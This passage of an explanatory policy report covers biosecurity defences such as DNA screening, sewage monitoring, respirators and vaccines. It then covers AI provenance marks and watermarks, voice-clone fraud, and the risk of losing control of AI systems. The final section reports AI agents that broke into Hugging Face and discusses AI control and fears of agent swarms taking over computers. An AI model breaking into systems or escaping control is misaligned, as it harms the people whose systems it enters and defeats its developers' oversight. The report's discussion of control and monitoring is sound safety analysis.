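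The team reported the flaw privately to the programs' makers and worked with them on an update before publishing. After the update, the programs flagged 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those that seemed most likely to work. The 97% matters more because many of the other variants would probably do nothing. But the researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants would work and made none of the proteins, so the 97% depends on how accurate those predictions are.

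The repair went well because only a handful of companies make the screening software, and each update covers every supplier that uses it. But protein designers will keep improving their tools too, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules tied to fixed lists of sequences could soon become obsolete.

### What the law requires

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software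 and try to sneak orders past suppliers. Until now, suppliers have mostly vouched for themselves.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks it can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy but pointed out its gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the news report in Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for all its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that biologists can modify a pathogen in many ways without ordering DNA.

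The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Drug companies are among the main customers for synthetic DNA, and a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the requirement. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. The AI companies benefit when others pay to make misuse of their products less dangerous, but their self-interest isn't a reason to reject screening.

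Other countries are further behind.

| Place | Who must screen | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists | In force by stages until October 2027; wider bills pending |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there | A proposal from December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, though guidance asks all suppliers to do so | Voluntary since October 2024 |
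| New Zealand | Private suppliers, if a bill passes | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | Nobody, though the largest suppliers belong to the consortium | No national policy |

The European proposal is the strictest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. It would also replace differing national rules. France, for example, has added synthetic DNA to its list of controlled materials but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Health ministers first debated the proposed regulation in June, Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports. British guidance is voluntary but detailed. It recommends that suppliers ask regular customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic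 acid screening policies*.

Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules can influence foreign suppliers without a treaty. Americans buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want American customers have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the whole American market could cover about half of all orders worldwide. The November policy will cover a smaller share because it applies only to buyers with federal money.

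### The suppliers that don't screen

An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

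Screening works better when attackers don't know which suppliers do it. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of getting caught, while one who knows which suppliers don't screen has none. This secrecy is hard to combine with certification, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone can then see which ones are missing from the list. Getting the remaining suppliers to screen would be safer than trying to keep their identities secret.

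Not all smaller companies can afford their own screening teams. *Closing the implementation gap* reports that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science gives away screening software. An international technical standard has also existed since 2024, but neither the software nor the standard obliges anyone to screen.

Benchtop synthesizers let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier. The American policy requires new machines to refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This makes the handful of companies that build the machines the new point of control. But the requirement doesn't apply to machines that laboratories already own, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back.

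Screening cannot stop a government that makes its own DNA, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which it ran while a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, suggests some governments would do so. Screening works best against individuals and small groups, who have to buy what they need.

### Finding an outbreak early

Public health defences work the same way whether a virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat, and they still work if a supplier fills an order it should have refused.

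Authorities usually discover a new disease when doctors see enough strange cases to investigate. Testing sewage can give an earlier warning because people shed some viruses before they feel ill, or even if they never do. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage. The government offered a vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, although no one there had developed paralysis.

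Those scientists knew which virus to look for. Metagenomic sequencing can reveal a pathogen that nobody has seen before, because it reads all kinds of genetic material in a sample. However, nearly all the material in sewage is irrelevant. If one fragment in ten million comes from the new virus, a laboratory that reads ten million fragments will find one on average, which is easy to miss. Reading a billion fragments will turn up about 100. If that costs $1,000, a plausible price for a large programme, daily sampling at one site would cost $365,000 a year before staff and transport.

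Sequencing more helps detect an outbreak earlier. An outbreak that doubles every five days takes about 17 days to grow tenfold, so a programme that reads ten times as many fragments should detect the virus about 17 days sooner.

Airports are good places to look for new pathogens. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tests volunteers among arriving passengers, and in the winter of 2021–22 it found one variant of the coronavirus 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. The CDC has since also tested aircraft wastewater.

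Many countries already test sewage for known viruses, but metagenomic programmes are mostly small. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) describe the COVID-19 pandemic as a test that American monitoring failed, and they recommend continuous monitoring. According to Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

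Sewage monitoring can detect an outbreak, but detection protects people only if it leads to a response, and it comes too late for those already infected. Monitoring would also do little against an agent such as anthrax, which harms people who inhale it but doesn't spread from person to person.

### Respirators

Respirators can protect people from the first day of a pandemic, before anyone has identified the pathogen. An N95 respirator, the standard disposable type in the United States, filters out at least 95% of airborne test particles. In practice masks do much less for a population, mainly because people don't wear them all the time. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) handed out masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing one properly rose from 13% to 42%. In villages that received surgical masks, which filter less well than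 N95s, confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 11%.

People would have a stronger reason to wear respirators in a severe attack, but there might not be enough. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, and officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters last far longer than disposable ones like N95s and are easier to stockpile. At $40 each, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion, while COVID-19 cost the United States trillions.

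This defence is already available to buy. It would keep hospitals, power stations and food deliveries running while everyone else stayed at home, which may be the most important goal in the first weeks. It works even if nobody knows which pathogen the attacker used, but only against pathogens that people breathe in.

### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaning the air protects people without asking them to do anything. In a room where the air mixes well, a person's chance of infection is roughly

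1 − e^(−d),

where d is the average number of infectious doses that someone in the room inhales. Removing the virus from the air five times as fast cuts d to a fifth. If a person had a 50% chance of infection during a long meeting, d was about 0.7. Dividing it by five brings the chance down to 13%.

Buildings can clean their air with better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. The simplest method, four filters taped to a household fan, costs around $100. The CDC recommends cleaning equivalent to five complete air changes an hour, which many classrooms and offices don't reach.

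Some of the best evidence that ultraviolet light can reduce airborne infection comes from a hospital in Lima. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward with tuberculosis patients into rooms full of guinea pigs. With the lamps near the ward's ceiling off, 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis, compared with fewer than 10% when the lamps were on. Conventional ultraviolet light can hurt skin and eyes, so these lamps have to shine above people's heads.

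Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a shorter wavelength than conventional germicidal ultraviolet. It barely gets through the outermost layer of skin, so lamps can shine on an occupied room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) installed five lamps in a room-sized test chamber and pumped in bacteria. The lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98%, the same reduction that 184 air changes an hour would have achieved.

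It is much less certain that this prevents illness in ordinary buildings. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet light in Australian nursing homes and found no significant difference in respiratory infections in their main comparison, though a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Residents also catch infections in places without lamps. Far-UVC creates small amounts of ozone, and researchers have little data on people who spend years under it. Lamps cost several hundred to a few thousand dollars, so few buildings have them.

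Filters are ready now, but far-UVC needs larger trials before governments spend heavily on it. Both would take years to reach most buildings. Their great advantage is that attackers would find it hard to adapt to them. A filter traps a virus like any other particle, even if the virus has an unfamiliar sequence that can get past screening software.

### Fast vaccines

Designing a vaccine is already quick. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, nearly eleven months after the sequence came out. Companies spent most of that time on trials and manufacturing.

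Even at that speed, vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year, Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the delay to 100 days. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) calculated that this would have saved a further 8 million lives from COVID-19. Both figures come from models, and the second assumes that factories and clinics could have kept up.

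CEPI planned to spend $3.5 billion over five years on work that includes developing vaccines for each major family of viruses in advance, so that only the last steps remain when a new member appears. This approach would work less well against a pathogen that an attacker had altered to escape existing immunity, or one from a family that nobody has worked on. Political decisions can also undo the preparation. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects worth almost $500 million that were working on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies can redesign fastest.

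Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity. AI may well improve vaccine designs and help choose which candidates to test, but vaccines would still need the testing and manufacturing that Toner pointed to.

Even a vaccine that is ready in 100 days could arrive too late. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, it reaches about 100 million by day 100, ignoring the slowdown as fewer people remain to infect. If it doubles every ten days, it reaches about 100,000. Respirators and clean air could slow the spread enough for the vaccine to arrive in time.

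### Does biology favour the attacker?

Pessimists point out that an attacker can choose the pathogen and when to release it. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they worry that a cure would come too late. Even a small chance of success per attempt makes a catastrophe likely if enough people try.

The optimists' best evidence is that biological attacks have rarely succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the cult had used a strain harmless enough for animal vaccines. The novices in the laboratory trial also failed mostly at physical work, even with AI advice.

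This evidence is weaker than it looks because few groups have ever tried, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if many did. An AI adviser might also have told the cult that it had the wrong strain. Physical bottlenecks probably still stop most untrained people, but they offer much less protection against a competent biologist, who already has the skills and may have access to the materials.

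Later defences have to cover that case, and they can do so even if none of them is excellent. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. An epidemic shrinks if that number stays below one. A measure that cuts transmission by 40% lowers it only to 1.8. Three such measures, if they work independently, lower it to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.65, and the outbreak dies away.

The result depends on coverage, as it did with software fixes. If the same three measures reach only half of the places where people infect each other, each measure cuts transmission by about 20%. Each infected person then still infects about 1.5 others on average, so the epidemic keeps growing, although more slowly. A more contagious virus would need stronger measures, and nobody has tested such a combination against an engineered pathogen.

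Layered defences could contain many attacks, but most of the layers don't exist yet at the necessary scale. Within a year or two, a government that started now could stockpile reusable respirators, bring nearly every domestic DNA supplier under a screening law, and expand metagenomic monitoring at airports. Cleaning the air in most public buildings would take much longer, whereas open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. Gronvall, who supports screening, calls it one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Those investments would also save lives in natural pandemics, so they are worth making even if no terrorist ever succeeds.

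## Can provenance marks protect people from fake media and impersonation?

A fake video or cloned voice usually does harm only if someone believes it. The main exception is fake sexual images of real people, which hurt the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. For other fakes, defenders can try to help people find out where a picture or recording came from by attaching a signed record to it, hiding a watermark in it, or using software that guesses whether AI made it.

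### Signed records

The best-known signed record is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes down facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model.
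2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one pixel.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of the key.
4. The newspaper crops the picture. Its editing program adds a second record, with a new hash and signature, and keeps the first as part of the picture's history.
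5. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures and certificates.

An AI image generator can sign its output in the same way, and the record then names the AI system.

If everything matches, the reader knows that the owner of the key vouched for these facts and that nobody has altered the file since. The facts may still be misleading. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and in 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates.

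A missing record proves almost nothing. Most cameras don't make one, and many websites discard it when they shrink an uploaded picture.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive even if the attached record is lost. Google's watermark, SynthID, marks images, audio, video and text made by Google's AI. People can't see or hear the mark, but Google's detector can find it.

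The statistics are easiest to follow with text. In a simple scheme, a secret key sorts the possible next words into a green half and a red half at every step, and the model slightly favours green ones. A person who doesn't know the key picks green words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, that means about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.

A 200-word text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in roughly one unmarked text in 100 million. The same 70% share is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. In a 20-word text it amounts to 14 green words, and about 6% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least that many.

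SynthID's text method is more elaborate, but its detector also adds up many small pieces of evidence. For images, Google trained one neural network to spread a faint pattern across the picture and another to find it.

A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI made or edited the content. If the detector finds no watermark, the content may be genuine, it may come from another company's model, or editing may have weakened the mark.

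### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier looks for traces that AI tends to leave, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Nvidia's new video detector, for example, scores each frame and then the whole video. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) had mixed results with a demonstration version of the detector.

General-purpose chatbots are poor substitutes for these tools. The Star's *AI's blind spot* (2025) reports that people in the Philippines asked a chatbot about a viral image of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The chatbot failed to recognise the image as fake, although it had generated it.

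AI text detectors can miss AI text or wrongly flag human writing, and their record on one error is a poor guide to the other. Epoch AI tested three detectors in June 2026, using work by 99 authors. The detectors caught AI text from simple prompts almost every time but missed far more when the AI imitated a particular author, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. An earlier test found that two detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai, reliably recognised human writing as human, which is reassuring for honest students but doesn't show how much AI text the detectors miss.

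Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are fake. The classifier catches 90% of the fakes (90 items) and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 real items (495 items). Only about 15% of the 585 flagged items are fake. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The same classifier is much more useful to a fact-checker whose readers send in only suspicious pictures. If half of 10,000 such pictures are fake, it flags 4,500 fakes and 250 real ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct.

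| Tool | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The owner of the key vouched for the file, and nobody has changed it since | Almost nothing |
| Watermark | A particular company's AI very probably made or edited the content | This company's detector found no mark |
| Classifier | The content resembles AI output | The content doesn't resemble the AI output that the classifier learned from |

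### Do the marks reach the viewer?

Most people will see a mark only if a social media platform shows it to them. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, Content Credentials are effectively useless on platforms that don't implement them.

Tests have found that platforms fail to label much AI-generated media. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

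Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Whether a platform labelled an item depended largely on which tool had made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026). Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The OpenAI results suggest that the technology works when both the generator and the platform use it properly.

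Watermarks have a different weakness, because ordinary editing can damage them. In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through the company's public detector, which recognised all 40. Reuters then cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that the detector missed 55% of the cropped versions. With only 40 images, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, but even 40% would be a serious problem because people often crop pictures. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

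Cropping a text weakens the evidence for a green-word watermark because that evidence, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length. If someone keeps a third of a text that scored 5.7, the score drops to about 3.3. A detector with a threshold of 4 would recognise the original but miss the excerpt. The developer could lower the threshold, but the detector would then wrongly flag more genuine content. Image watermarks are more complicated. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in detecting fake media, says in University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026) that some designs cope with cropping better than others, and that resizing and heavy compression can also weaken a mark.

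People who want to check an image have to guess which company's tool to try. OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID in 2026, but OpenAI's detector still recognises only its own content, and the EBU notes that it can't check videos yet. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies with popular AI generators and found none from seven of them. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised all the test images from its own company's generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Someone could get negative results from all six on a suspicious picture and still not know whether it was real.

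### What the law requires

The European Union and California both began to require marks on 2 August 2026.

In Europe, Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must put machine-readable marks on what the systems generate. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility.

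A law that delayed parts of the AI Act gave providers whose systems were already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They can show they comply by following the voluntary code described in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, or by using an equally good method of their own. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code usually requires at least two layers of marking because no single technique is reliable enough. A company might combine a signed record with a watermark, so that one remains if the other is lost. Free-form text needs only one layer, since it can't carry an attached record.

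California's law was due to take effect in January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to August and then rewrote it in September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the changes. The law originally covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers any system the public in California can use. It exempts text but still requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free tool for checking them. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label.

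| From | Place | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | EU | Developers of new AI systems | Mark output in machine-readable form |
| August 2026 | EU | Organisations that publish deepfakes | Tell viewers |
| August 2026 | California | Developers of image, video and audio generators | Hide marks in output; offer a checking tool |
| December 2026 | EU | Developers of systems that were on the market before August | Mark output in machine-readable form |
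| January 2027 | California | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Find marks, show them and not knowingly strip them |
| January 2027 | California | Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer models that fail to mark output |
| January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users attach marks to what they record |

A breach in California can cost $5,000 for each day it continues, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

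The duty on platforms could do the most good, since the audits found so many labels missing there. But the law, as published in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), excuses platforms from acting on marks that don't follow a widely adopted standard, so a platform may be able to ignore a company's private watermark.

### Who puts the marks on?

All these duties fall on companies that authorities can identify and fine. Big developers are likely to comply eventually. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. But a fraudster who runs an altered open-weight model on a private computer doesn't have to mark anything.

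Legislators have tried to regulate these models too. The first draft of the European code suggested training the marks into the weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, so that every copy would include them. But anyone with the weights can change them. California's rule for download sites may keep unmarked models away from casual users, but it can't recall copies that people already have, and a site abroad may ignore it.

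Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 AI-generated pictures. Ordinary users made 950 of them with popular tools, and the provenance marks survive. Fraudsters made the other 50 and left them unmarked. The platform can truthfully report that it labels 95% of AI pictures, even though it has labelled none of the ones meant to deceive.

Marks on AI output still have some value. Many deceptive pictures start as jokes or advertising and mislead people only when someone reposts them without context. Some deceivers are careless or use whichever tool is easiest. But checking tools can find only marks that somebody chose to add.

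Authenticating genuine material avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require fraudsters to cooperate. A newspaper that signs its photographs wants the signature to stay intact so that readers can find it. An impostor can copy the newspaper's logo but can't produce its signature without stealing the signing key.

Much genuine footage will carry no provenance mark. Leica began selling a camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 has signed its photographs since 2025, but people keep phones for years, and much important footage comes from bystanders with old ones. A witness to police violence may also have good reasons not to attach a record that could identify the device. If viewers came to distrust everything unsigned, they would distrust footage from these people first. Signing therefore suits organisations that publish regularly, such as news agencies, election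 offices and banks, much better than it suits the public.

If someone uses AI to remove a stranger from the background of a genuine photograph, the file's mark may make the whole scene look invented. California's revised law tries to prevent this by requiring the mark to state whether AI created or altered the content, and by exempting minor changes such as cropping and adjusting the colour (CalMatters, 2026).

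### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels showing where a picture came from seem to increase trust in genuine news. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed each participant previews of six news articles, with or without these labels. People who saw the labels found the pictures more credible and trusted the news source more. This is encouraging for publishers, but the experiment measured trust. A label helps people judge correctly only if it raises trust in true material more than in false material.

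Labels on AI content lower trust more indiscriminately than their designers intend. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. People seem to read "made with AI" as a warning about the facts, though it only describes how the text was produced. Labelling a headline as false lowered its perceived accuracy about three times as much.

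Warning people that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing them, even if they believe the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime. Some participants got a warning that the video was fake, and many of those who believed the warning still let the confession influence their view of the person's guilt.

Labelling only some fakes can also mislead people about the rest. In experiments by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), attaching warnings to some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed someone had checked those stories. If AI labels have the same effect, a platform that labels half of its fakes will make the other half more convincing, and that half is likely to include the most deceptive ones. Platforms could reduce the risk by explaining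 what a missing label means, but few users would read the explanation.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that AI can fake a video, a politician caught on camera can call the recording a fake.

People have already tried to dismiss real media as fake. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument, which would have let any famous person escape responsibility for public remarks. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, though many other people had photographed and filmed the same crowd.

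The best experimental evidence suggests that politicians can sometimes win back support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by a statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before good AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against such denials.

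Signed records can weaken such denials. If a reporter's camera signed the footage, the politician has to explain away the signature as well as the pictures. But if signing became widespread, liars could cite a missing signature as a reason to doubt any unsigned recording. They could also cite a classifier's false alarm on a genuine one. Most real evidence will be unsigned for years, so journalists and courts will still have to check it against other recordings, witnesses and physical details, the method that exposed the claim about the Harris crowd.

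### Voice-clone fraud

Provenance marks are least useful against a cloned voice on the phone. A fraudster takes a short recording of someone from social media, uses AI to copy the voice, and calls a relative, pretending to be that person in jail or in hospital and in need of money at once. An ordinary phone cannot display a watermark, the sound quality of a phone line may damage one, and the victim has minutes to decide.

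Listening carefully doesn't help people much in detecting cloned voices. In a study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), people who heard a real voice and its AI clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as AI only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

Developers have also done little to prevent cloning. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four did not meaningfully check whether the speaker had consented. According to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), scams that include voice cloning and AI-assisted phishing cost Americans more than $1 billion a year. The Senate presents the state's labelling law as a step against these scams, but the law binds the makers of AI generators, and a victim would have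 to record the call and upload it to the right company's tool to benefit.

Hanging up and calling the relative back on a number already on hand works much better. This defeats even a perfect voice clone, because the fraudster controls the incoming call but usually not the relative's phone. The FBI also advises families to agree on a secret word. Both methods are free and will work just as well as AI improves.

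Two attacks on companies in 2024 show how much these checks matter. In Hong Kong, an employee of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. A few months later, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded just like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller hung up when the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

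A company shouldn't have to rely on one employee being that alert. It can require a second person to approve any large transfer after phoning the requester on a number from the company's directory. The second approver has to use a separate channel because a colleague who joined the same fake video call would probably have been fooled too.

Banks can protect people who don't think to call back. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before to investigate it. The delay gives the victim time to reach the real relative, and a better voice model can't shorten it. Phone fraudsters depend on companies that can refuse to serve them, like the spammers who could replace everything except their banks.

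Imperfect classifiers are also useful for checking payments. Suppose the 10,000 items in the earlier example are payments, and the 100 fakes are frauds worth $5,000 each. The bank flags 585 payments and calls each customer. At ten minutes each, the calls take about 98 hours of staff time and could save up to $450,000. Although 85% of the flags are wrong, most of the people affected lose only a few minutes. Telling the public that 495 genuine photographs are fake would do far more damage.

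Banks also have to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Some let customers into their accounts this way, and in 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own British bank account with an AI copy of his voice. A code from an app or a physical security key is much harder to imitate, although fraudsters can still trick people into reading a code aloud.

None of these checks works every time. Fraudsters tell their victims to keep the call secret and coach them to lie to the bank, and a customer who insists a payment is genuine will often get it through. Longer delays would catch more fraud but also hold up people with a real emergency. Fraudsters can also ask for gift cards, which no bank can recall. Several American states now require shops to post a warning beside the cards.

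## Which AI harms cannot be left to defence?

People can protect themselves against a faked voice on the phone by hanging up and calling the real person, but some AI harms give them no such chance. A capable AI system could act before anyone has prepared for it. A fake sexual image hurts the person it shows even if nobody believes it. Citizens whose government uses AI to spy on them may have to rely on that same government for protection.

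### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system does things its developers and users don't want and can't readily stop. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a scale of severity from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belong near the mild end, since people regained control and the damage was small.

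Defence against misuse relies on the adaptation buffer, but there is no such delay if the model itself causes the harm. The model has the ability as soon as its developer has trained it, perhaps before anyone has finished testing it. People may also be unable to recover, because they can't repair the damage while the system is still causing it.

Toner's case for adaptation covers only misuse, and she sees some promise in chip features that would help the United States and China each check that the other is keeping an agreement on advanced AI.

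Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptations for a slow loss of control that nobody intends. In their scenario, institutions hand over one decision after another because AI seems cheaper or better than human directors, policymakers and commanders, until people can't follow the records without help from AI auditors. They suggest keeping AI out of high-stakes roles until it has passed something like a drug trial, and requiring human approval for certain decisions. A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have required such approval for launching nuclear weapons.

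These measures suit gradual change, because people have time to reverse each step. They would do little about an AI system that escapes during a test. They also depend on institutions that gain from automation, and a company in a hurry can easily turn its human reviewer into someone who approves everything.

After the July incident, security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and they expect alignment to get harder as agents improve. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle course. They agree with the specialists that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents.

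Kapoor and Narayanan put most of their hope in AI control, which limits the damage an agent can do even if its alignment has failed. They want more research on it, tools that make the existing techniques easy to use, and standards for how AI companies organise themselves so that staff use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. AI control resembles a defence because it works even when the model misbehaves. But only the organisation running the agent can install it, so the plan depends on that organisation complying. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

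They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities, partly because the recent trouble came to light while agents were still far from causing serious harm. That is encouraging, but a few early warnings don't guarantee that the next failure will also be small.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He supports a slowdown now because AI has started to speed up the development of its successors, and because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over computers across the internet. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

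His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks, and have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would support them where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democracies would also seek a deal with authoritarian governments.

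Two months later, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. He still rejects a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, his proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block the training as well as the release.

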